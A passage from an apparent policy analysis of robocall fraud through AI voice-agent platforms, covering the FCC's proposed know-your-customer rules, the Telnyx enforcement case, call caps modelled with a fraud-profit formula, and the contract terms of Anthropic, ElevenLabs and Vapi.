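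Many honest start-ups show several of these signs. INCOMPAS objected to the last one in particular, because businesses often register in a different state for ordinary legal and financial reasons. It also said that providers frequently need a long investigation to tell whether an address is a shared office.

A warning sign should lead to more questions, not an automatic refusal, because most of the customers it flags may be honest. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 new customers are fraudulent, and that a set of signs flags 80 of them along with 10% of the honest customers. If the platform refused everyone it flagged, it would turn away 80 fraudsters and 990 honest businesses, so only about one in 13 of the customers it refused would be fraudulent.

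A customer's behavior during the check can also be evidence. The attorneys general quoted 2023 standards from the identity company Numeracle, which list warning signs such as vague answers, pressure to sign quickly, claims of huge call volumes from a company with few staff, and unprompted interest in how the identity check works. Staff can notice these signs in conversation, but a platform that approves customers automatically will miss most of them.

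#### Checking again

A customer can change after passing the first check, so the FCC asks whether providers should verify customers again when their traffic changes suspiciously, or at regular intervals such as every year. INCOMPAS supports repeat checks only after suspicious changes. It warns that regular checks would interrupt service for people who had done nothing wrong, especially older customers who might struggle with the process. The attorneys general consider an annual check a reasonable minimum, with extra checks when warning signs appear.

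Whether a platform should repeat a check depends on what it is checking. It can confirm that a company is still registered without contacting anyone, so it could do this every year with little trouble for the customer. Asking every customer for a new photo of a passport would be far more trouble and would probably reveal little.

The proposal also covers the internet address from which a high-volume customer's calls will come, which could reveal a sudden move abroad. INCOMPAS argued that such addresses change constantly, can be disguised, and often belong to a shared network. Calls made by hosted voice agents also normally leave from the platform's servers, so the phone company would see the platform's address instead of the operator's. The platform can see where the operator logs in from, so it is better placed to use this signal.

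#### What has happened since

The FCC has apparently not yet adopted the identity rules. PYMNTS's *FCC Proposal to End Anonymous Prepaid Phones Sparks Privacy Backlash* (2026) reported in June that the agency had set no timetable for a final decision, and comments closed in July 2026. The attorneys general support having the rules start six months after the government gives the paperwork its necessary approval, while INCOMPAS wants at least twelve months.

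In November, the FCC adopted other robocall rules that are easy to confuse with this proposal. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes new certifications for internet-phone providers that want to obtain US phone numbers directly. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, reported that the November 19 vote also barred several Chinese telecom firms from obtaining numbers this way. These rules govern which phone companies can get numbers and do not appear to change what a phone company must ask its own customers.

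If adopted, the FCC's proposal would bind originating providers, a category that may not include many agent platforms. It could still affect those platforms indirectly. The FCC asks whether phone companies should collect more information from customers that use dialing platforms with weak identity checks. If this were required, operators on such platforms would face extra questions from their phone companies, which would give the platforms a commercial reason to improve their checks.

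### Knowing the business as well as the name

The FCC asked whether a name, an address and two numbers would be enough to identify malicious callers before they make illegal calls. The attorneys general said they would not be enough, and want providers to understand what the customer does and who is behind it.

Each business customer would have to name its parent companies, everyone who owns at least 10% of it, and the trade names its owners have used in recent years. It would also describe the calls it plans to make, explain how it obtains people's consent, and supply sample scripts. The provider would ask whether another phone company had ever suspended the customer or its owners, and look for past penalties over illegal calls.

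A voice agent composes its replies during the call, so a platform should treat a customer's sample script as a statement of purpose that it can later compare with actual calls. If a customer said its agent would remind patients of appointments and the agent starts asking for bank passwords, the platform can act without deciding whether each sentence is fraudulent.

Much of the verification is cheap. The attorneys general suggest calling every phone number the customer gives, looking up the company in public registers, and checking that its address exists and makes sense for the business. Staff can also search the web to see whether the company copied the text and pictures on its site. A contact email should use the company's own domain, not a free email service. The attorneys general do not think a provider needs to hire a specialist firm for any of this.

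When a customer claims to be a bank, the most useful check is to look the bank up in a regulator's public register and then contact it using details found independently of the customer. An impostor can easily copy a real bank's name, address and registration number onto a form but cannot answer that bank's main phone line.

The attorneys general also want providers to finish verifying customers before any calls go out, because free trials can otherwise let unverified customers make calls. Trials are common among software companies and help honest customers compare products. A platform could still offer them by letting unverified customers call only phones they have shown they control.

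### What AI companies check

Several voice-agent companies already do parts of this. For example, Retell AI's support staff ask blocked customers questions that cover much of the Lingo list. ElevenLabs also checks customers at sign-up, but the Consumer Reports test showed that these checks did not establish a customer's right to clone a particular voice.

Model developers have tied identity checks to particular capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations that use its API to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This limit resembles Retell's rule of one account per person, and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new company name using the same person's ID.

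A check of this kind identifies an individual, while the bank and Lingo procedures try to establish that a business exists. Either check alone leaves room for fraud. A passport shows who opened the account, but not whether that person works for the company named on it or whether the company does what it says. Company records are often public, so anyone can submit a copy. A platform therefore needs evidence linking the person to the company, such as a reply from the company's own email domain or a call to its listed number.

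OpenAI went further with Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, which uses identity verification to decide who can use its models for sensitive security work with fewer restrictions. The same model skills can help someone repair a system or attack it, so OpenAI may not be able to judge a request without knowing who is making it and why. Requests to voice agents can be just as ambiguous, as the bank call example shows, and a platform could reserve its riskier functions for customers it has verified more thoroughly.

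### How well identity checks work

In the best-known field test, for *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should establish who their clients are. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and keep its ownership confidential. They varied the emails at random, with some describing a customer with an ordinary background and others hinting at corruption or terrorist financing.

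In 48% of their replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the international rules in an email did not make firms more likely to ask for identification. Firms asked for certified documents much less often when the supposed customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules.

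These percentages describe only the firms that replied, and some of the others may have ignored the email because it looked suspicious. The experiment also measured whether firms asked for documents, not whether they would have spotted a forgery. It is still strong evidence that a formal rule can fail in practice. The result for extra payment is worrying for platforms because their most profitable new customers are often those that want to make the most calls.

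The findings also cast doubt on any later check that relies on company papers. If a firm sets up a company without asking who owns it, the company still receives a genuine certificate of incorporation, so a platform that examines only the certificate will find nothing wrong.

#### Front companies

The attorneys general report seeing more "shelf" companies in the phone industry. Someone registers such a company, leaves it inactive for a few years, and sells it to a buyer who wants to appear established. The registration date is real, so the company will pass a simple age check. The attorneys general suggest looking for signs that the company did business in those years, such as trade-show visits, memberships in industry associations or old advertisements. They give no figures for how common shelf companies are.

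Eight states sued John Spiller in 2020 over billions of illegal robocalls, and he agreed to a court order that barred him from the robocall business. The states later found that he had started at least four more companies, and that at least two of them had sent or routed illegal robocalls after the order. One company listed Spiller's stepfather, who had no experience in telecoms, as its owner and officer, but Spiller helped run it day to day and could sign for its bank account.

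The attorneys general say stricter checks would probably have kept these companies off the network. That seems likely for any company that named Spiller, because a search for the name would have found the court order. The stepfather's company is a harder case because its owner on paper was a real person, and a search for that person would not necessarily have led to Spiller. A provider would have had to ask why someone new to telecoms was running a phone business, or who controlled the bank account. The bank knew who controlled it, but a phone company or platform usually has no way to see that information.

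#### False and borrowed identities

Two privacy organizations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, doubt that the FCC's proposal would stop serious criminals. Their *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) argues that anyone already committing fraud can probably produce false records or records that lead nowhere. As evidence of forgery, it cites a 2024 alert from the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau about deepfake media used against banks.

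CDT and EPIC also cite the largest robocall operation that the FCC has investigated, which placed more than five billion calls in three months through shell companies, aliases and short-lived phone providers. They believe the operation's credentials would probably have satisfied the proposed checks. The case is weaker evidence against those checks than it appears, because a check cannot work if the phone company responsible for it is part of the scheme. The case shows that phone companies need to be checked too.

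INCOMPAS similarly says, from the industry's experience, that sophisticated criminals already pass identity checks with legitimately obtained credentials and begin sending illegal calls once they have service. Criminals who steal or buy a verified account gain the same advantage. INCOMPAS concludes that providers must also monitor traffic, though it has a commercial interest in keeping identity rules flexible.

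There is little direct evidence of how much identity checks reduce fraud. The attorneys general, drawing on their investigations, say that stricter checks would "indisputably" help. CDT and EPIC say that the FCC has shown no evidence for its specific proposal. Counting the criminals caught after passing a check cannot show how much fraud the checks prevent, because criminals who gave up at the sign-up page leave few traces.

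Identity checks are probably most effective against people who want many cheap accounts, because each new account requires another person or company. They are less effective against a well-funded group that can buy established companies. Even then, misleading records can contain useful evidence, such as a payment or a phone number that also appears on another account.

### Privacy and exclusion

The strongest opposition to the FCC's proposal concerns ordinary phone users. The proposal would cover everyone with a phone plan, including people who now buy prepaid phones without giving a name. CDT and EPIC warn that this would endanger whistleblowers and people fleeing violent partners. They also doubt that phone companies can protect the data. A breach at T-Mobile in 2021 exposed the Social Security and driver's license numbers of about 77 million people, and a 2024 breach at AT&T exposed the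 call and text records of roughly 110 million customers.

The FCC answers that investigators need accurate records to find criminals. The EFF, a digital-rights organization, replied that the agency should first get every phone company to adopt call signing, which fewer than half have fully adopted. Signing would not require new data from customers, but it cannot replace identity checks, because the grade on a signed call is only as reliable as the phone company's knowledge of its customer.

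The privacy dispute is narrower for companies that rent out voice agents, because their customers are mostly businesses, and few businesses have a good reason to phone thousands of people anonymously. CDT and EPIC themselves say any stricter checks should focus on high-volume callers, customers that buy numbers in bulk and customers based abroad. They would require providers to encrypt the data where possible, use it only against fraud, keep it for the shortest necessary time and give it to the police only through proper legal process.

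A business check still involves personal documents, usually those of an owner or employee. A platform can keep passport scans off its own systems by having a specialist company inspect the documents and report only the result. However, this gathers documents from many platforms in one place, where a single breach would affect them all. Deleting the scans soon after the check would limit the damage, but it would also leave investigators with less to examine if a document later proved to be false. This is the main argument for the FCC's four-year retention period.

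Some honest people cannot pass a standard identity check. CDT and EPIC cite estimates that nearly 29 million US citizens of voting age lack a valid driver's license and that more than seven million have no current government photo ID. Someone buying a first phone cannot meet a requirement to provide a second phone number. INCOMPAS would accept a verified email address instead, which removes that obstacle with little downside.

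Among business customers, this problem mainly affects sole traders, new companies and people who work from home. A cleaner who wants an agent to confirm bookings may have no company papers, website or office. A platform could accept other evidence, such as a tax record or a trade license, and allow only a small number of calls until the customer has built up a history. It should also have a person who can review refusals, since an automatic system will keep rejecting the same unusual but honest applicant.

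CDT and EPIC note that, according to the FTC, a large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from abroad. INCOMPAS replies that many lawful companies run customer support for Americans from other countries, and that providers should judge the whole relationship instead of treating every foreign caller as high-risk. A foreign company's records may be harder to verify, which is a reason to spend more time checking them but is not evidence of fraud.

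### Costs for small companies

The FCC expects its proposal to add minimal cost because many phone companies already check their customers. INCOMPAS disagrees, particularly about regular re-checks, which it says would most burden companies that lack the staff or systems to do them. It also fears that the proposed per-call penalty could threaten small providers that made an honest effort. The FCC counts 4,276 of the 4,682 wired phone carriers in the United States as small businesses.

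The attorneys general oppose any exemption for smaller providers. In their experience, illegal calls have often entered the network through these companies, and a lighter rule for them would attract the customers that larger ones had turned away. This argument is persuasive, but it does not show that every company needs the same process. Calling a customer and looking up its registration cost roughly the same per customer for a company of any size. Secure storage for identity documents has a large fixed cost, so it costs a small firm more per customer, and a small firm would benefit most from keeping fewer documents.

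Another dispute is over how detailed the rules should be. The International Center for Law & Economics argues for judging providers by results, because they know their own customers and traffic better than the FCC does. It says a single checklist would treat a rural household and a wholesale phone customer alike. INCOMPAS adds that criminals adapt to a fixed list faster than regulators can change it. The attorneys general answer that the FCC has tried the flexible approach since 2020, and that the industry as a whole failed to do enough.

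INCOMPAS proposes a safe harbor as a compromise. The FCC would publish a basic set of checks, and a company that carried them out would be presumed to comply. Other companies could show that different methods worked equally well. The safe harbor would give small companies certainty, but they might do the listed checks and then stop looking. The protection should therefore not cover a company that later ignores clear signs of fraud.

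### Relying on another company's check

An operator may go through an identity check at its bank, phone company, agent platform and voice company. To avoid the repetition, the Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group, asked the FCC in April 2026 to let providers rely on checks that others had already done. The FCC declined for now, saying that such "KYC portability" could create a loophole and be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves.

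The New Hampshire case, in which Lingo relied on Life to identify Life's customers, supports the FCC's caution. If every company in a chain relies on the one before it, a customer who gets past a weak check at the first company can get past all of them. The first company also earns money from the customer and may lose the sale if its checks are too thorough.

But some reliance is hard to avoid, and even the bank rule allows a little. A bank that issues a credit card can get identifying information from an outside source instead of collecting the taxpayer number from the customer. The FCC asks whether a phone company should get a safe harbor for using an accredited third party to verify customers. Unlike a reseller, an accredited checker has no calls to sell and can lose its accreditation for poor work. INCOMPAS wants any such system to be open to competing suppliers, so that small phone companies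 do not have to buy an identity product that their larger rivals control.

Agent platforms could divide the work in a similar way. If an operator brings a phone number from Twilio, the platform can ask for proof that Twilio verified the business and its right to use the number, and confirm this with Twilio. The operator then wouldn't have to send the same certificate twice. The platform still wouldn't know what the agent will say, so it would have to ask what the calls are for and check that the answer fits the business.

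## Limits on new and high-volume accounts

Some fraudsters will pass any identity check, so a platform also has to decide how much to let new customers do before they have a track record. In 2020 the FCC recommended that phone companies be cautious about granting access to high-volume calling, but set no numerical limit. The first company the FCC accused of breaking its know-your-customer rule had let two new accounts place almost 1,800 calls in less than a day.

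### The Telnyx case

Telnyx sells internet phone service and tools for building voice agents. On February 6, 2024, someone using the name MarioCop opened two Telnyx accounts and began using a service for outgoing calls only. Telnyx classed both accounts as "Level 1", its category for customers without high-volume access. In its formal response to the FCC, Telnyx (2025) said it had required the customer to accept its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and had collected a name, physical address, business email address and IP address. Sift, an outside fraud-screening company, had also reviewed the customer.

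The calls began the same day. A recorded message claimed to come from the FCC's "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist, and the scheme included a demand for $1,000 in gift cards. The people called included more than a dozen FCC staff and some of their relatives. Telnyx blocked both accounts within 17 hours of the first call and reported the incident to the FCC, which could not identify the person behind them. *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (Rupy, Scott and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 1,797 calls, and Telnyx says that 1,117 of them were completed.

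In February 2025 the FCC proposed fining Telnyx $4,492,500, or $2,500 for each of the 1,797 calls, arguing that the company had not done enough to find out who its customer was. The warning signs included a hotel's address and an untraceable payment in Bitcoin, according to the National Law Review's *Dumbest Scheme Ever*.

Telnyx's main defense is that the FCC never required perfection, as the agency said in its 2020 order. Telnyx argues that the FCC has now replaced that standard with strict liability, under which a company is at fault whenever a fraudster gets through, however careful the company was. It says it blocks about half of attempted sign-ups, and that only about 0.2% of its customers have ever been the subject of a traceback request. It also objects that the only precedent the FCC cited was the Lingo settlement, which came six months after the MarioCop calls.

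The complaint about fair notice is somewhat persuasive, because the FCC had repeatedly declined to say which checks it expected. The statistics are less persuasive, because a low rate of traceback requests mostly shows that Telnyx's customers are honest and is weak evidence of how well Telnyx examines new ones. Lawyers at HWG LLP concluded from the FCC's notice that a phone company may not accept a customer's details without checking them, and that blocking illegal calls quickly will not excuse a poor initial check.

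Telnyx also told the FCC that it does not allow high-volume traffic on accounts like these, but whatever limit it applied allowed about 1,800 calls overnight. A hard cap of 50 calls per account would have stopped MarioCop at 100 calls in total, even if every other check had still failed.

The FCC has apparently not yet issued a final order in the case. In a February 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, Telnyx (2026) described the case as pending and complained that the FCC has no deadline for a decision. In June the Court ruled that the FCC's fines do not violate the right to a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). That ruling weakens another of Telnyx's objections. Even without a fine, Telnyx says the accusation lost it many customers and substantial revenue. The industry group that runs tracebacks also suspended the company, but had reinstated it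 by April 2025, according to Communications Daily's *Telnyx* (2025).

### What a cap does to a fraudster's profit

A simple formula shows why the number of calls matters so much. Fraud pays when

n(pv − c) > a

where n is the number of calls before the platform cuts the fraudster off, p is the share of calls that succeed, v is the amount taken from each victim, c is the cost of a call, and a is the cost of getting an account.

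If we assume that one call in 1,000 succeeds, each victim loses $1,000 and each call costs $0.20, the average call brings in $1 and earns a profit of $0.80. At that rate, the 1,797 calls in the Telnyx case would have earned about $1,438 before account costs, and a cap of 50 calls would have cut this to $40. Nobody knows how much MarioCop made, if anything.

There is evidence for two of the assumed values. ViKing's designers estimated that each call made by their automated phone-scam system cost $0.39. The median loss that Americans reported from fraudulent calls in 2025 was $1,835, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which four other consumer groups joined. The table changes one value at a time.

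| Assumption changed | Profit per call | 50 calls | 1,797 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.80 | $40 | $1,438 |
| Each call costs $0.39 | $0.61 | $31 | $1,096 |
| Each victim loses $1,835 | $1.64 | $82 | $2,938 |
| One call in 10,000 succeeds | −$0.10 | −$5 | −$180 |
| One call in 100 succeeds | $9.80 | $490 | $17,611 |

The success rate matters most, but it is also the least well known value. A fraudster loses money with or without a cap if only one call in 10,000 succeeds, but even 50 calls are worth making if one in 100 does. A cap does almost nothing to stop a fraudster from cloning a finance director's voice to request a single large payment, which may take only one call.

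#### Several accounts, several days

A fraudster can get around a cap by opening more accounts. With 36 accounts and 50 calls on each, they could make 1,800 calls and earn $1,440 before account costs. If each account costs $10, the profit is $1,080. If each costs $50, the scheme loses $360. Unless the platform notices that one person controls all the accounts, a 50-call cap deters this fraudster only if each account costs more than $40. Without the cap, an account would have to cost more than $1,438. Identity checks raise the price of an account, and with a cap they need to raise it much less to deter the fraudster.

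A daily cap also loses its effect if nobody reviews the calls, since an account making 50 a day reaches 1,797 calls in 36 days. A low cap leaves less evidence of fraud, too. If one person in 200 complains, which is again an assumption, 50 fraudulent calls have only about a 22% chance of producing any complaint, while 1,797 calls are almost certain to produce at least one. A first day without complaints is therefore weak evidence that an account is honest. An agent platform can compensate by examining the transcripts of all 50 calls, if it keeps them.

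### How a customer can earn more access

The strictest limit is to allow no calls until the checks are finished. The FCC has asked whether to require this, and how long a renewing customer should get to complete its checks before losing service. This limit is weak on its own. Telnyx, for example, completed its standard checks before MarioCop made any calls.

A platform can base a customer's first cap on what the customer says it will do. The National Consumer Law Center wants phone companies to learn each customer's expected traffic so that they can investigate when the actual traffic differs. A dental practice with 600 patients has no obvious reason to call 5,000 numbers, and a platform that knows how many patients the practice has can set a cap that won't interfere with its normal calls.

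A platform could also restrict what a new customer's agents say. It might offer a few approved scripts, such as an appointment reminder, and let the customer change only the name and date. It would have to turn off any feature that lets the customer replace the instructions for individual recipients, because the customer could use it to bypass the approved script. Approved scripts suit reminders and surveys much better than sales or technical support, where the customer needs to write its own instructions.

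A deposit that the platform keeps when it finds fraud changes the other side of the formula by adding to the cost of the account. In the example, a deposit of $1,500 would wipe out the profit from all 1,797 calls. But it deters only people who pay with their own money, since a fraudster using a stolen card loses nothing. It also ties up cash that a new business may need, and the platform would have to state clearly in the contract when it may keep the deposit.

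Limits can then rise as the customer builds a clean record. Phone companies already use good records this way when extending credit. T-Mobile, for example, lets customers who have paid for a prepaid plan on time for 12 months switch to a plan billed afterwards without a credit check. A calling record is easier to fake than a payment record, because a fraudster can spend a month calling friends' phones. The platform should therefore count only calls to a normal spread of recipients, and raise the limit in steps instead of removing it. A fraudster who behaves well for months will still get through, but the wait makes the account more expensive.

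### HighLevel's checks before dialing

MarioCop accepted Telnyx's acceptable-use policy and then made the calls anyway. A limit built into the dialing software does not depend on the customer's good faith. HighLevel, the marketing platform that rejects calls to people who have opted out, also enforces several numerical limits before its voice agents can dial:

- Each "location", which usually means one business's account, can make one call a minute and 100 calls a day. The software moves any further calls to the next day.
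- An agent can call the same person once a day, and no more than four times in 14 days.
- Calls can go only to US numbers, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the recipient's time zone. Federal telemarketing rules allow calls from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m.

Customers cannot turn off any of these rules. When a business first enables outgoing calls, the software also scans the business's terms and conditions for wording about consent, then repeats the scan later in case the wording has changed.

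On a system like this, two accounts would have needed nine days to make MarioCop's 1,797 calls, and none of the calls could have gone out at night. The limit of one call a minute also gives staff time to react to an early complaint, because the first 100 calls take more than an hour and a half.

HighLevel designed these rules to keep ordinary businesses within the law, and they are weaker against fraud than they look. The daily cap applies to each location, so someone who controls 20 locations can make 2,000 calls a day. The cap is also the same for new and long-standing customers, which makes it easy to understand and hard to dispute but gives customers no reward for a clean record.

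### The cost to honest newcomers

A clinic that wants to remind 2,000 patients about flu shots would need 20 days under HighLevel's cap and 40 under a flat cap of 50 calls a day. With a limit that started at 50 and doubled daily, it would finish on the sixth day. A fraudster caught at the end of the third day would have made 350 calls, worth $280 on the earlier assumptions. Doubling the limit would save the clinic at least two weeks and allow the fraudster only somewhat more calls, as long as somebody checks the calls in those first days.

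A platform can roughly estimate how much delay is worth imposing. Suppose again that 100 of every 10,000 new customers are fraudulent, that each has one account, and that the platform catches each of them within a day. A cap of 50 calls reduces the amount each fraudster takes from $1,797 to $50. This saves victims about $175,000 in total, or roughly $18 for every honest newcomer. By this measure, the cap is worthwhile only if it costs the average honest newcomer less than $18.

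That figure is low, and it leaves out the annoyance to everyone who received a fraudulent call and hung up. But a cap doesn't affect customers that never reach it, so the average burden can stay very small if the platform sets the first limit just above what most new customers need and lets the rest ask for more. A school that has to tell 3,000 parents about a burst pipe cannot wait six days, so platform staff should be able to confirm who is asking and lift the limit within the hour.

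Refusing customers does more harm than delaying them. Telnyx cited blocking half of attempted sign-ups as proof of its diligence, and attached complaints about its checks to its response. Some of the people it turned away may well have been honest. A low cap with light checks often suits a small customer better than full access after a long investigation.

### A fixed penalty for each call

Under its 2026 proposal, the FCC would write the amount from the Telnyx case into its rules. Any originating provider that failed to know its customers, or to take due care to keep them from making illegal calls, would face a base penalty of $2,500 per call. The FCC reasons that this ties the penalty to the harm done, whereas a penalty per customer would be the same for ten illegal calls as for ten million.

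A per-call penalty gives phone companies a strong reason to cap calls from new accounts. With a limit of 50 calls, one fraudulent account would expose the company to a base penalty of at most $125,000, or $2,500 per call. But that is far more than the loss from a typical call, which was $1 in the worked example. It would match the harm only if the FCC punished about one such call in every 2,500. A company that took the risk seriously might turn away any new customer that looked even slightly unusual, since the profit on a small account could never cover the penalty.

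Critics also question whether the FCC should set penalties per call. The law firm Roth Jackson, in *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced*, pointed out that the FCC had charged Telnyx per call for one or perhaps two failures to check a customer. INCOMPAS adds that a poor identity check does not make the customer's calls illegal, and fears that a company could owe $2,500 for every lawful call it carried while its checks fell short. It wants the FCC to count only calls that involved fraud or an intent to deceive.

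The National Consumer Law Center supports per-call penalties only for companies that willfully fail to identify their customers and then carry those customers' illegal calls. INCOMPAS's limit would not have helped Telnyx, because the MarioCop calls were plainly fraudulent. The National Consumer Law Center's limit might have, since Telnyx did collect a name and an address, though the FCC still called its conduct willful.

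## What contracts with customers can and cannot do

A platform that could owe thousands of dollars for each illegal call has reason to make its customers promise not to place any, and to make them pay if they do. Few small operators negotiate these promises. If a customer has signed nothing, for example, ElevenLabs treats use of its agent platform as acceptance of the terms.

Three sets of terms from late 2026 show what operators agree to at different points in the chain. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business access to the Claude language models. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026) cover voice agents built with the company's synthetic voices, and Vapi's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover its agent platform. The last column of the table lists what each clause needs to work.

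| Clause | Anthropic | ElevenLabs | Vapi | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Long list, including scams and impersonation | Separate policy that also covers attempts | Any illegal purpose, or posing as someone else | A way to see what agents say and do |
| Consent of people called | General duty to obey the law | Obtain it and keep proof for at least five years | Operator pays for breaches of robocall law | Someone who compares the proof with actual calls |
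| Operator's own clients | Must follow the usage policy | Policy covers resellers and their products | No resale under the standard terms | A reseller with a business to lose |
| Inspection | Customer must help verify its identity and use | Customer must produce proof of consent after a complaint or inquiry | No such clause | A way to test the customer's answers |
| Indemnity | Outsiders' claims, with no cap | Claims and regulators' fines | Claims and losses, possibly capped | A customer with money, and a court that can reach it |
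| Suspension | On reasonable belief of a violation | On reasonable suspicion of fraud | At once if Vapi faces serious legal risk | A warning sign and an off switch |

### Rules about what agents may do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans scams, phishing, fake identities and automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. It also requires agents that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI. Vapi's rules are much shorter and prohibit creating voice agents "for any illegal purpose". A fraudster breaks both, but the detailed policy is more useful to a careless business, which may not know that its sales agent has to say it is AI.

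Detailed rules can also make a breach easier to find. ElevenLabs requires an outgoing call to open with the name of the business and the call's general purpose, and anyone with a transcript can check whether it did. Twilio's *Voice Services Policy* bans a high monthly volume of unanswered calls from one number, a low average call length, and "an unacceptable number of complaints". Twilio can enforce the first two from its call records, without listening to calls or proving that anyone lied. But the rule on call length can also catch honest businesses, because some legitimate calls, such as appointment reminders, are short.

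The companies also rule out the excuse that the software acted alone. Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do the same for users of its agent features.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 model developers and counted 127 different restrictions. Developers make the policies binding by including them in their terms of service or licenses. They also filter training data and train models to refuse some of the requests the policies prohibit, so part of a policy may take effect even if nobody invokes the contract. Klyman found that enforcement is difficult and that developers rarely disclose how they do it. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how likely a customer who breaks a rule is to lose service.

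### Consent records and the right to inspect them

Under US robocall law, a business generally needs a person's signed, written agreement before it makes a marketing call to them with an artificial voice. Vapi's *TCPA Consent Guide* explains this rule to customers and supplies sample wording for the disclosure. Careless operators therefore have less excuse for not knowing the rule, but Vapi's standard terms do not require customers to keep the signed agreements or show them to Vapi.

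Where the law calls for consent, ElevenLabs requires the operator to keep proof of it for five years, or longer if the law says so. ElevenLabs can ask for a copy in connection with a claim, complaint, regulatory inquiry or investigation, and the operator may black out anything irrelevant. ElevenLabs cannot use this right to spot-check a customer that nobody has complained about, so it is narrower than a general right to audit.

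Anthropic's right is broader in one respect, because Anthropic does not have to wait for a complaint. Customers must "cooperate with reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with its usage policy, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. However, Anthropic's direct customer may be an agent platform that has never seen the operator's consent records.

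An inspection can be quick if the platform chooses the sample. Suppose a business lacks consent from 10% of the people it calls. If the platform picks 20 calls at random and asks for the consent records, the chance that at least one call lacked consent is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A careless business will probably have to admit that the record is missing. Because a fraudulent business can forge 20 records in an afternoon, the platform would also have to contact some of the people named on them.

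Under their standard terms, none of the three companies has the right to visit an operator's office or examine its accounts. Large customers may agree to more access in a negotiated contract, which would override Vapi's standard terms. But the customers most likely to sign one are established companies, which the platform already knows the most about.

### Duties passed down to the operator's clients

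When an operator resells access, the supplier usually has no direct agreement with the operator's clients, so suppliers make the operator responsible for what those clients do. Twilio's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires customers to tell their own users about the rules, holds customers responsible for their users' violations, and allows Twilio to suspend a customer over a single user's violation. OpenAI requires customers who create synthetic voices from text descriptions to pass on its rules about disclosing AI speech. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who uses its services through a reseller or another company's product, although a court might hesitate to enforce it against someone who never agreed to it.

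This arrangement gives an honest reseller a strong reason to screen its clients, since it could lose its whole business over one fraudulent client. But a supplier may hesitate to carry out the threat when that would also cut off hundreds of honest clinics and lose their fees. ElevenLabs partly avoids this problem by reserving the right to suspend a single agent, phone number or workflow. A smaller penalty is easier to impose early, while the evidence is still uncertain.

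Passing duties down to a reseller also achieves little if the supplier never checks that the reseller carries them out, as Lingo Telecom's reliance on Life Corporation showed.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

In an indemnity, the customer promises to cover losses that its conduct causes the platform. ElevenLabs' unusually direct version makes the operator reimburse "any fine, penalty, charge, or surcharge" that a regulator or phone company imposes on ElevenLabs because of the operator's use. Vapi's indemnity covers losses from breaches of the law and names the main US robocall statute. Anthropic's covers lawsuits and similar claims by outsiders when a customer or its users break the usage policy, except to the extent that the claims arise from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

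Vapi's indemnity may be worth less than it appears, because its terms limit each party's liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees and do not clearly exempt the indemnity. Anthropic's terms have a similar limit but expressly exempt indemnities. In ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), the limit protects only ElevenLabs.

Suppose a Vapi customer made the 1,797 calls from the Telnyx case, paid 20 cents for each, and left Vapi facing the $4,492,500 penalty the FCC proposed for Telnyx. If the cap applied to the indemnity, the customer would owe Vapi about $359.

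Even without a cap, the customer would need to have the money. Steve Kramer was easy to identify but said he would not pay his FCC fine. The FCC never identified the person behind the Telnyx calls, so Telnyx would have had nobody to bill.

A platform that wants to collect money from a customer must usually go to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Anthropic and its US customers must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle, and then arbitrate in San Francisco. Vapi allows 60 days for informal talks. These procedures suit disputes between companies that expect to stay in business, but an award against a company with no assets, run by someone using a false name, is worth almost nothing. ElevenLabs requires both sides to keep arbitration documents confidential, which could stop other platforms from learning about a bad customer.

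The indemnity can also make the wrong party pay. Vapi holds customers responsible for all use of their login details, "with or without your knowledge", and Anthropic holds them responsible for all activity under their accounts. If a thief takes over a clinic's account, the clinic may have to pay for the thief's calls, because it is the only party the platform can find.

### Suspension

A platform can suspend a customer much more easily than it can enforce an indemnity. It needs only a reason to act and the technical means to stop the service, even if it can't find the customer's assets or doesn't know who the customer is.

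ElevenLabs can suspend service when it "reasonably suspects fraudulent or abusive activity", and it can restrict a single agent or phone number without notice. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give notice. Vapi can suspend service without notice if a customer's conduct may expose Vapi to material legal liability, which would cover an obvious scam. Vapi must give a customer at least ten days to fix an ordinary breach before terminating the contract over it.

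A ten-day period makes sense for a business that forgot to add an opt-out message. It is far too long for a scam, since an account limited to 100 calls a day could make another 1,000 in that time. The platform therefore has to decide early which kind of customer it is dealing with, and it cannot rely on the contract to determine this.

Letting platforms suspend customers on limited proof protects the people called, but honest customers bear the losses when a suspension is mistaken. Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. ElevenLabs lets customers appeal and tells them how when it notifies them of a decision. For a clinic that depends on automated reminders, the speed of an appeal probably matters more than the legal wording of the appeal terms.

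### Why a clinic complies and a front company does not

A simple model shows why the same contract affects customers so differently. A customer has a financial reason to keep a promise when

g < q × min(L, A)

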